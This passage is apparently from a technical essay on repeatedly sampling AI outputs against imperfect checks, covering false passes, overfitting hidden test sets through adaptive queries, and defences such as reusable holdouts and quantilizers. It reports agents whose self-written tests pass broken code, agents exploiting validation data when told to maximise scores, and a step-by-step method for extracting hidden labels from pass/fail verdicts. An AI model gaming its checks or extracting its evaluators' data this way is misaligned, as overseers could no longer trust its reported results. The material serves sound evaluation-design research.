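Stroebl and colleagues studied the question with HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. They used each problem's original tests as the gate and a much larger set of tests as the truth. For HumanEval, they used at least 200 programs per problem from each model, and 1,000 from Cohere's Command Light, which often produced no passing program. For MBPP, they used 50. One program that falsely passed was meant to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed the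 error because they contained only whole numbers.

Passing programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For many of these models, a program that had passed the tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many times it retries, because retrying can only raise its accuracy to that of its passing programs.

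This finding is consistent with Iyengar's result, described in the last section, that HumanEval's tests passed 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs but 31% of GPT-4o's. Iyengar presents that result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but it measures the share of wrong programs that pass (the false-pass rate), while theirs measures the share of passes that are false. If 5% of a weak model's programs are correct and the tests pass 1.5% of the rest, 22% of its passes are false. If 90% of a strong model's programs are correct and the tests pass 31% of the rest, only 3% of its passes are false, because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

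Stroebl and colleagues looked for the best number of attempts by giving one point for releasing a correct program, subtracting a penalty for releasing a false pass, and counting an empty result as zero. They averaged the score over 1,000 random orderings of each problem's 200 programs. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the score did not penalise extra attempts. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all. In the example with 1,000 bugs, the best limit with a four-point penalty is four attempts.

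They found that passes that took more attempts were more often false, and they attribute this to a split in difficulty, with most problems either easy or hard for a given model. In a simplified version based on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy and the rest are hard. The model's programs are correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. As a result, 16% of passes on the first attempt are false, 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

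The effect was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best limits on attempts were much higher when a false pass carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Much of the gap between weak and strong models came from coding problems with poor tests, such as the 70 of 150 HumanEval problems where more than 10% of passing programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues left out 14 HumanEval problems and 57 MBPP problems because of faults in the benchmarks or disagreements between the two sets of tests, though they report that the disagreements made little difference.

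The results may also not carry over fully to other settings. The models may have seen the original tests in training, which would help them pass without solving the problem. People wrote those tests, whereas deployed agents often rely on tests written by a model, which may also reject correct programs. Nobody measured how much harm a false pass does in a real project, so the limit of five depends on an assumed ratio. That limit would be too strict for a throwaway script and perhaps too generous for code that handles passwords.

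### Evidence from newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly measured the share of passes that were false on mathematics problems, where many false passes are lucky guesses that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. They studied a common way of making training data, in which a model generates solutions until one passes an automatic check. Human experts and two language models judged a sample of the solutions that had passed.

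| Judge | Passed with 2 attempts | With 3–4 attempts | With 5–8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 28% false | 35% false | 49% false |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 10% | 13% |

All three judges found the same trend, but the language models' figures were about a quarter to a half of the experts'. A developer who used one of these models to audit late passes would see the rise but badly underestimate its size.

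Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected false share must rise under some simple assumptions. The check passes every correct solution, and it passes wrong ones at the same rate, ε, on every problem. Before the first attempt, every value of the model's chance of solving the problem is equally likely. If the first pass comes on attempt N, the expected false share then works out as

εN / (1 + εN).

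With ε at 10%, this is 9% on the first attempt and 50% on the tenth. With ε at 19%, it matches the experts' 28% at two attempts, then gives 36–43% at three or four and 49–60% at five to eight, slightly more than they found. Assuming a constant ε matters because it rules out the leaky tests that reversed the trend earlier.

Uneven difficulty also makes extra attempts less productive than you would expect from the average success rate. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

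Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, accounts for this when it divides a fixed budget between models, attempts and checks. It estimates the spread of difficulty and the gate's errors from a small labelled trial, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task. On new tasks, the best version of the planner for each setting came within 0.65 percentage points of the allocation that was best in hindsight. Treating errors as independent roughly tripled the shortfall on the mathematics problems, from 0.54 to 1.69 points.

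However, the planner doesn't show how many attempts are safe. Iyengar counts a false pass and an empty result equally as failures, so an extra attempt on a task can never lower the expected score. This is the same as setting Stroebl and colleagues' penalty to zero. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a false pass makes the developer think a bug is fixed, when an empty result would have left them aware that it was still open.

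*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current coding agents, including some built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In each of the 73 tasks, an agent built one software feature in two to ten stages, extending its own code each time. The agents could run their own tests but never saw the results of the hidden tests. They ended 74% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 53% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely above the 50% rate for all stages. Used as a gate, the agents' tests would have passed about 77% of working stages and 70% of faulty ones, so a pass was almost no evidence that a stage worked.

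An earlier failure made a pass even less reliable. When the previous stage had passed the hidden tests, 29% of passes on the agent's own tests were false, compared with 76% when it had failed them. Wang and colleagues report that in 95% of stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

These were successive stages, not repeated attempts at one task. Hard tasks explain only part of the difference. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, success on the hidden tests still fell from 73% to 29% after a failure. They traced 73% of failures in later stages at least partly to defects the agent had left in its own code. An earlier failure was therefore evidence of defective code as well as of a hard task. Defects could also carry over in a retry loop that keeps editing one patch, but not in one that starts each attempt from a clean copy.

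### Checking the same output again

Late passes can also be worse because a noisy gate has checked one output several times. If a flaky test suite rejects a patch and the developer runs it again without changing anything, the patch gets another chance to pass by luck. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives the arithmetic for a wrong output that has a 1/4 chance of passing each check. If one pass in three independent tries is enough, its chance of release is

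1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or 58%.

Allowing three tries raises a correct patch's chance of passing only slightly, from 90% to near certainty. A wrong patch's chance rises proportionally more, so the ratio between the pass rates of correct and wrong patches falls from 3.6 to 1.7. A release is therefore much weaker evidence that the patch is correct.

When a script reruns the same patch, earlier failures are evidence that the patch is wrong, even for a single task. Suppose half of the patches are correct and, as before, correct patches pass 90% of the time and incorrect ones 25%. A patch that passes on its first run is correct 78% of the time. A patch that fails twice and then passes is correct only 6% of the time, because a correct patch would rarely fail twice. A script that logs only the final pass discards this evidence. The earlier failures can be ignored if each attempt is a fresh patch for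 a bug of known difficulty, because they concern other patches.

A majority vote uses all the results. With three independent checks, the wrong output must pass at least two, which has probability 5/32, or about 16%. Lu shows that if wrong outputs pass at most a third of the time and correct ones at least two thirds, a majority of N independent checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18) for odd N. This guarantees an error rate below 1% with 83 checks, though far fewer are enough when each check is more accurate than the bound assumes.

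The guarantee fails if the tests make the same errors on every run. If a gap in the tests always lets the same quarter of wrong patches through, and the tests always reject the rest, the false-pass rate is 25% however many times the developer runs them and whether the developer requires one pass or a majority. Only a different check, such as a new test for the missing case, would lower that rate.

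Language-model judges often fall between these extremes, and a majority vote over repeated checks can then lower the share of passing answers that are correct. In an example from Iyengar, 60% of wrong answers each pass a single check three times out of four, and the other 40% each pass one time in twenty. A single check therefore passes 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many checks passes 60%, because it accepts every answer that passes more often than not. If 40% of all answers are correct, and 90% of those always pass while the rest never do, voting passes no more correct answers than a single check, and the correct share of passing answers falls from 56% to 50%. If each correct answer instead passes a single check 60% of the time, the vote accepts all of them, and the correct share rises from 46% to 53%.

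Voting therefore helps when it multiplies the pass rate of correct answers by more than that of wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, using nine judge calls instead of one raised the share of passing answers that were correct on 86% of the GPQA science questions but lowered it on 61% of the MATH-500 questions. A developer can check which case applies by running the judge several times on a few answers known to be right or wrong.

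### Candidates from a common source

When the candidates share a weakness, earlier failures are also evidence that a later pass is false. In Matt MacDermott's earlier example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, a model that passes the test has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many fail before it.

Suppose instead that all the ideas come from one research programme. There is a 50% chance that its approach is sound, in which case 20% of its ideas work, and a 50% chance that none of them do. On average, 10% of ideas still work, and a model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure makes it more likely that the programme's approach is unsound. After five failures, the next model to pass has a 34% chance of being aligned, and after nine it has a 21% chance. The chance falls even though the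 test is as accurate as before, because later passes are more likely to come from a programme whose ideas don't work.

Switching to another source helps only if it doesn't fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B solved much the same mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. Each solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, combining the models would have added about 5 percentage points to the success rate, but it added only 1.6. Iyengar also examined 175 coding agents, and all of them failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

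Repeated failure may also mean that the gate is wrong. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found 28 defects in the hidden checks they had built for a benchmark of large programming tasks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. If a gate rejects correct outputs, retrying selects for whatever mistakes the gate accepts. Rao and colleagues showed this by replacing 20% of the reference answers in their training data with "0". The model matched a corrupted answer 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with sixteen.

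The way candidates fail can help show whether the gate or the source is at fault. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, three models produced identical currency figures that disagreed with the reference, which included a scale factor that the instructions never defined. But agreement doesn't prove that the gate is at fault, because models can share an error. In another task, four candidates agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the reference had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring it, while the grading program had not.

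## When candidates learn from earlier verdicts

The formulas for retrying and best-of-n don't cover adaptive search, in which earlier verdicts shape later candidates. Such a search can produce a candidate that suits one set of tests but is no better on anything else.

Suppose a developer is building an automatic reviewer that labels patches as correct or wrong. The test set contains 2,000 patches, half of them correct, for which engineers have recorded the right label. The developer can see the patches but not the labels. The gate passes a new reviewer if it labels more of the 2,000 correctly than the best one so far. A search can get a perfect score without using any information about the code:

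1. Label every patch by tossing a coin, which gets about 1,000 of them right.
2. Change the label on one patch and submit the new list.
3. If the list passes, the new label is right. If it fails, the old label was right.
4. Keep the right label and move on to the next patch.

After 2,000 verdicts, the reviewer labels the whole test set correctly. On new patches it still guesses at random, so it is right half the time. If the search had instead submitted 2,000 independent sets of random labels, the best would have scored only about 54% on the test set.

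In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a search that works faster when verdicts are few. It needs a gate with a fixed pass mark, here 50%. The search submits random lists of labels. Passing lists are right slightly more often than chance on this test set, about 50.9% of the time on average. The search then gives each patch the label that most of the passing lists chose. Blum and Hardt discard failing lists, but reversing every label in a failing list makes it as useful as a passing one. With that change, 100 verdicts are enough to score about 57%.

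### Counting what the verdicts reveal

A sequence of T pass-fail verdicts has at most 2ᵀ possible outcomes. If the developer fixes the search procedure and any random numbers it uses in advance, the verdicts determine the final candidate. The test set can then affect the choice only through the verdicts, so the final candidate carries at most T ln 2 nats of information about the test set, or one bit per verdict.

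Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a limit on the bias that this information can cause. If a score is the average of n independent pass-fail results, and the choice of candidate conveys I nats about the noise in the scores, the chosen candidate's score exceeds its true value on average by at most

√(I/(2n)).

The reasoning resembles that behind Mroueh's limit on how far best-of-n can move mean quality, which was the standard deviation times the square root of twice the KL divergence. Here the standard deviation is that of a score on n tasks, which is at most 1/(2√n), and the information I replaces the divergence. Substituting T ln 2 for I gives a ceiling of √(T ln 2/(2n)).

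The table compares this ceiling with what the searches above achieve on 2,000 patches. All figures are averages, in percentage points above the true accuracy of 50%.

| Verdicts | Best of unrelated lists | One label at a time | Majority vote of random lists | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 25 | 21 | 42 |
| 2,000 | 3.8 | 50 | 29 | 59 |

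The first search gains so little because its candidates are independent of the verdicts. It ends by choosing one of T lists, so its choice conveys at most ln T nats, or 4.6 for 100 lists. An adaptive search with 100 verdicts can use up to 69 nats. The winner's curse inflates scores in both searches, but the information behind it grows logarithmically with the number of attempts in the first search and linearly in the adaptive one.

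More detailed feedback increases the maximum information a gate can reveal each time. A gate that reports how many of the 2,000 patches a reviewer labelled correctly has 2,001 possible answers, so each report can reveal up to 7.6 nats, about eleven times the maximum for a pass-fail verdict. An error message that names the failed test can reveal even more.

The ceiling accounts only for chance in which 2,000 patches ended up in the test set. If the engineers mislabelled some patches, or if the patches differ from those the reviewer will see in use, the score is misleading before the search begins. The calculation also doesn't apply to a few unit tests picked by a programmer, because they are not a random sample of the inputs a program will receive.

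### Why most searches stay below the ceiling

A verdict conveys a full bit only if a pass and a fail were equally likely, given everything that came before. Changing one label at a time meets this condition exactly. But when a developer submits a version that is much better or much worse than the current one, the verdict is almost certain in advance and provides little information about the particular test set. Russo and Zou simulated a similar case using 1,000 noisy estimates, only one of which had a true value above zero. As that value increased, the choice of the highest estimate became more predictable, and both the information and the bias fell.

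To bias the score that the developer reports, the information must also concern the noise in that score. In another of Russo and Zou's examples, a researcher picks the biological marker that varies most between patients and then reports its average. With normally distributed data, the sample average is independent of the sample variance, so the reported average is unbiased, however heavily the choice relied on the data.

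Mostly negative verdicts reveal less because fewer sequences of them are possible. If a gate passes 5% of candidates, each verdict conveys at most 0.20 nats on average instead of 0.69. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by limiting how often the rarer answer may occur. If the search has to stop after 100 verdicts or five passes, whichever comes first, the number of possible histories falls from about 10³⁰ to 79 million, and the ceiling for 2,000 patches falls from 13 points to 6.7. The same count applies when failures are the rare answer.

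Counting histories can also give a guarantee for a single run, whereas Russo and Zou's bound is an average over many possible test sets. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, derive such a guarantee for a gate that reports only whether a model improved on the best so far. With 5,000 test examples and at most 50 submissions, they can estimate the first model's accuracy to within 2.4 percentage points and the seventh improvement's to within 4.7, with 95% confidence that all seven error margins hold at once. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, similarly count histories to set error budgets for promotions, which a later section describes.

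### Hiding and rounding the score

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* protects a test set that a developer wants to consult many times. When the developer asks how accurate a candidate is, a program called Thresholdout compares the candidate's accuracy on the developer's separate training data with its accuracy on the hidden test set. If the two differ by no more than a small threshold, the program returns the training figure, which the developer could have calculated anyway. Otherwise, it returns the test figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

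The developer therefore learns little from questions that reveal no overfitting. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so that changing any single test example hardly affects the probability of each answer. This property, called differential privacy, defeats the search that changes one label at a time, which works only if a single patch can decide the verdict. The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

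Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem and the remedy on artificial data with 10,000 variables and labels set by coin toss. A simulated analyst checked whether each variable correlated with the label in the same direction in a 10,000-example test set as in the training data. The analyst then built a classifier from 500 variables that passed. It scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points, the size of the threshold. When 20 of the variables carried a weak but real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the threshold and noise were smaller than the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover this experiment.

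Blum and Hardt designed a defence for competition leaderboards called the Ladder. It releases a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a set margin, only if a submission beats the previous best by that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions are made. The margin also stops the search that changes one label at a time, because one more correct label out of 2,000 raises the score by only 0.05 percentage points.

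On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test examples. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can make the error ten times as large. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of ((log k)/n)^(1/3), so the same change raises its limit by only about a quarter. However, because of the cube root, halving the limit takes eight times as much test data instead of the usual four. Competitors also get no credit for real improvements smaller than the margin.

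Blum and Hardt tried their majority-vote attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels. They adapted it to the Ladder by keeping only the lists that improved the best score. Scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as chance alone would produce. Each improvement makes the next one harder for random lists, so the number of improvements grows only with the logarithm of k. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

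### Experiments with hidden checks

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, compared several of these defences against one attack. They studied agents that earn a reward for reducing their prediction error on a fixed set of grid puzzles, which the agents cannot inspect. The attacker could make 8,000 queries against a set of 200 items and saw only the released scores. The loss on any one item was capped at about 4.6. Mittal and Gupta measured the gap between the attacker's apparent improvement on those items and its improvement on fresh ones, and counted the attack as successful if the gap exceeded 1.64, the most that their theory attributes to chance in which items were chosen.

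| What the attacker saw | Mean gap | Runs above 1.64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Scores on fresh subsamples | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| A single release | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

With raw scores, a larger test set also helped prevent the attack, which succeeded in every run with up to 800 items and in none with 3,200 or more. The zero success rates show that hiding small changes in the score can stop a search that depends on them, but a search that makes larger changes might still get past rounding. Fresh subsamples left more than 40% of the original gap, so an attacker can still gain something while staying below the threshold.

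An agent that writes its own tests can change them instead of learning about a hidden set. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model revised both its program and its tests for it. The researchers then scored the final programs on unseen versions of the games, such as ones where the controls sometimes repeated the previous move.

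All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5 gave its Pong program a perfect score, but the program lost by 21 points, the maximum margin. Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one but later overwrote it while their tests continued to pass.

Guo and colleagues added a hidden check that compares each new program with the current one on games the model cannot see. The check returns only "accept" or "reject", and it restores the previous program and tests if performance clearly declines. On Breakout, the final score improved for all six models. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5. Two rules that constrained the models' own tests were much less effective. One allowed only changes that made the tests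 stricter, and the other required programs to beat a trivial baseline. With either rule, four of the six models did worse than with no protection.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the check being external. In a smaller comparison with four models and equal numbers of candidates, the average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the model's own tests served as the gate and the system restored the old version after a rejection, and 15.4 with the hidden check. So most of the gain here came from not overwriting good programs. The main Breakout experiment showed a larger advantage for the hidden check, but it had only three runs per condition, and their results varied widely.

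When the models were told their scores on the hidden check rather than just whether it accepted their programs, five of the six did worse on average and the sixth did equally well. This fits the counting argument, although other effects of showing a score could also explain it. In one longer run, the check accepted two programs and rejected the next 19. There are only 210 ways to place two passes among 21 verdicts, so the sequence conveys at most about 5.3 nats to someone who already knows there will be two. Accepting the second program was still a mistake, because it raised the score on the hidden check from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the final evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8.

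### Why heavily reused benchmarks have held up

Evidence from machine learning suggests that adaptive search doesn't usually come close to the ceiling. If it did, the field's best-known benchmarks would be nearly useless, because researchers have built on each other's scores for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two of these benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures closely. Accuracy dropped on the new images, by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test sets corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. Overfitting through reuse would have produced the opposite pattern, with recent models losing part of their lead. Accuracy more likely dropped because the new images were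 somewhat harder.

A later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, summarised in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), also found little sign of substantial overfitting. This is stronger evidence than a similar result from a benchmark that researchers used less competitively, because Kaggle competitors had a direct incentive to raise their scores.

One explanation is that researchers often ask only whether a new model beats the best so far. Blum and Hardt point out that ignoring small differences in this way is in effect using the Ladder. Another is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues, so a thousand models amount to far fewer independent chances to get lucky. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting is also harder when each example has many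 possible labels. Learning that an answer is wrong then doesn't reveal the right one, unlike in the patch example.

The size of the test set also matters. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so 1,000 pass-fail verdicts could inflate a score by at most about 8 points, compared with 42 points for the 2,000 patches. A gate of 50 tasks would be small enough to run after every change, but ten verdicts could inflate its score by up to 26 points. The good record of large benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about small private test sets.

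Studies of hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training, show similar results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from over-tuning to the validation score in about 60% of runs. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data. Using the test set inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than scores vary between random splits of the data. Rankings stayed essentially the same when every model was tuned on the test set. However, the 30 settings in each run were drawn independently at random, so the experiment measures best-of-30 selection, not a search that learns from earlier verdicts. Fregonara and colleagues also cite work by Koleiev and colleagues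 (2026), in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test data reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

Bertran and colleagues tested adaptive search using research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The agents tried to improve models on eight datasets, for tasks including image classification and language modelling. Agents that learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Seeing full scores gave agents more opportunity to overfit without helping them find better models.

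The researchers then tested how much a successful strategy depended on the validation data. One agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, or word fragments, and a fresh agent received the summary and the training data but had no access to the validation set. The new agent mostly matched the original performance. In one language-modelling run with about 30 non-standard choices, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at eight. A summary that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of a validation set, which may be why ordinary research overfits less than the ceiling allows.

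The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the validation data was more than 10% better than on data the agents had never seen. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short description. This reproduction test identified every checkpoint that had exploited the validation data and wrongly flagged 9% of those that had not. A developer who suspects that a candidate has learned the test set can run the same check without collecting new test data, but must build the candidate again.

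## Limiting attempts on a single output

Anthropic's sample goal for Claude Code limits the agent to five tries. Whether five is a sensible cap depends on what could go wrong. If the worry is a rare disaster, the cap should depend on how likely the disaster is on each attempt. If the worry is ordinary bugs, it should depend on how much harm a wrong patch would do and how much a correct one would help. A developer who can't estimate these can still limit how far selection moves the output from the base distribution.

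### Capping by rare harm

Suppose a single attempt has probability q of producing an output that is harmful and passes the gate. Making up to n attempts raises the probability of any output at most n-fold, so the chance of releasing a harmful one is at most nq. If the developer can tolerate a chance of t per request, the cap is

n ≤ t/q.

If one patch in a million deletes user data and passes the tests, and the developer tolerates one such release in ten thousand requests, the system can make up to 100 attempts per request. Over a million requests, that tolerance allows up to 100 deletions. If the tolerated risk per request is lower than the risk from a single attempt, even one attempt is too risky, and the developer needs a better gate or a safer generator.

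The rule assumes that every request might use all its attempts. When attempts are independent and q is the same for every request, the chance of a harmful release is q times the average number of attempts. That average is often much lower than the cap.

The main difficulty is that developers seldom know q. With plain sampling, they would need about three million outputs with no harmful passes to show, with 95% confidence, that q is below one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, where plain sampling is computationally infeasible. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if an output has a 10% chance of reaching each of six rising danger levels after reaching the one before, its chance of reaching the top level is one in a million, but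 each step is common enough to measure.

The value of q also differs between requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a given bad behaviour. They find that the highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set, which lets them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. A developer worried about the worst request as well as the average one could base q on such a forecast.

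The rule also needs a generator that stays the same from one attempt to the next. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose failed attempts stay in its context, the text it reads before trying again. The agent succeeds with probability p₀ on the first attempt and p₁ on each later one, so its chance of succeeding within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹].

With p₀ at 50% and p₁ at 20%, three attempts succeed 68% of the time, compared with 88% if every attempt were as good as the first. A failure can also change the probability of harm. If it makes a data-deleting patch ten times as likely, perhaps because the agent turns to more drastic fixes, the cap in the example drops from 100 to 10. In an adaptive search, q could keep rising, so a safe cap can't be calculated from the first attempt's q.

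### Capping by cost

Most false passes are ordinary bugs, and developers can usually put a rough price on those. Another attempt is worth making as long as

chance of a correct pass × benefit of a correct patch > chance of a false pass × cost of a wrong patch.

Both chances are for the next attempt after all earlier ones have failed. In the earlier example with 80% easy and 20% hard bugs, they change as follows.

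| Attempt | Chance of a correct pass | Chance of a false pass | Correct passes per false pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.2% | 1.8% | 22 |
| 2 | 34.1% | 2.3% | 15 |
| 3 | 26.5% | 2.9% | 9.1 |
| 4 | 18.7% | 3.6% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 12.2% | 4.1% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 7.5% | 4.5% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 4.6% | 4.7% | 0.99 |

If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after six attempts. If the harm is four times the benefit, they should stop after four attempts, and if it is more than about 22 times the benefit, they shouldn't use the agent for these bugs at all.

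The price of an attempt can lower the cap further. If each attempt costs 5% of what a correct patch is worth, the developer with equal costs and benefits should stop after five attempts instead of six. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, estimated the cost of attempts for one set-up of the coding agent OpenHands, restarting each failed task from a clean copy. Raising the cap from one attempt to four increased the share of tasks completed from 59.7% to 70.0%. The average cost per completed task rose from about $0.70 to $1.32, but each additional completion cost nearly $5, because spending across all tasks rose from about $0.42 to $0.92 per task.

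Extra attempts also take time. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a small coding model got 83% of the improvement available from 50 attempts within its first four, which took 1.35 times as long as one attempt. It got 93% within eight, which took 1.73 times as long as one.

Looking only one attempt ahead can mislead when later passes are more reliable than early ones, as in the earlier example where half the bugs had leaky tests. Most first-attempt passes in that example are false, so a developer who looks one attempt ahead and considers a wrong patch as harmful as a correct one is useful would never start. Yet retrying every bug until something passes would produce a small net gain, worth about 7 correct patches per 100 bugs. Comparing the total benefit and harm at every possible cap is therefore safer.

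A developer can make that comparison without running the agent separately for each cap by shuffling the order of recorded attempts, as Huang and Stroebl et al. did. Each shuffled sequence shows what would have happened with a cap of one, two, three and so on. This assumes that the attempts didn't influence each other. To count false passes, someone also has to check the passing outputs against a stricter standard than the gate.

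### Capping by divergence

A developer who doesn't know the gate's error rates can limit the KL divergence instead. For retrying, a limit of K nats requires a pass rate of at least e^(−K). For best-of-n, the developer chooses the largest n for which ln n − (n − 1)/n is at most K.

| KL limit | Lowest pass rate for retrying | Largest n for best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 nat | 37% | 6 |
| 2 nats | 14% | 19 |
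| 3 nats | 5.0% | 53 |
| 4 nats | 1.8% | 147 |

For a pass-fail gate, the rule limits how strict the gate may be. If the system releases nothing when its attempts run out, lowering the cap on attempts doesn't change the distribution of released outputs, so it can't reduce the divergence. The developer can still use failures to detect a task where the gate is too strict. If the pass rate on a task were at least 14%, 21 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so a run that long is a good reason to stop.

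For a reward model, Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the limit on n grow with the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, but this gives only its rate of growth. To set the limit itself, the developer needs some tasks with trustworthy labels to find out how much selection improves true quality before it starts to do harm. The rule suits graded scores, where too large an n can make the typical output worse, but not rare disasters, which barely affect the divergence.

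### Fixing the fraction instead of the threshold

A fixed pass mark selects more heavily on hard tasks than on easy ones. If half of the patches for an easy bug reach the mark and one in 1,000 does for a hard bug, unlimited retrying makes each passing patch twice as likely to be the output for the easy bug and 1,000 times as likely for the hard one. The quantilizer from Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper instead fixes the selected fraction, f, so the pass mark drops when a task is hard.

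This caps the amplification factor at 1/f, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution)/f.

According to MIRI, a quantilizer is the best strategy among those with the same limit on expected harm. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of outputs makes no output more than ten times as likely as it is in a single draw. Best-of-10 has the same limit, but its pick ranks at the 91st percentile on average, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer. The coding agent can approximate this quantilizer by writing 100 patches and releasing one of the ten highest-scoring at random. This keeps the tenfold limit but requires ten times as many patches as best-of-10.

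The guarantee is weak when the base distribution is already unsafe. If 5% of the agent's patches delete user data, choosing from the top 10% could raise that share to 50%. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Two choices in a row from the top 10% can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely, so a harm that requires both actions can become 100 times as likely even though each choice stays within the tenfold limit.

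Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilizing is better than copying human demonstrations or maximising the score. The paper models true performance as the score plus a hidden term for everything the score leaves out. If the hidden term can make an action much worse than its score but not much better, a quantilizer offers the best guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit, copying or maximising offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. If an action can be arbitrarily better or worse than its score, only copying has any guarantee.

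Carey tested this on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised its score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximising agents on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain copying only with the hopping robot, and then only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than copying on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the strategy in the theorem.

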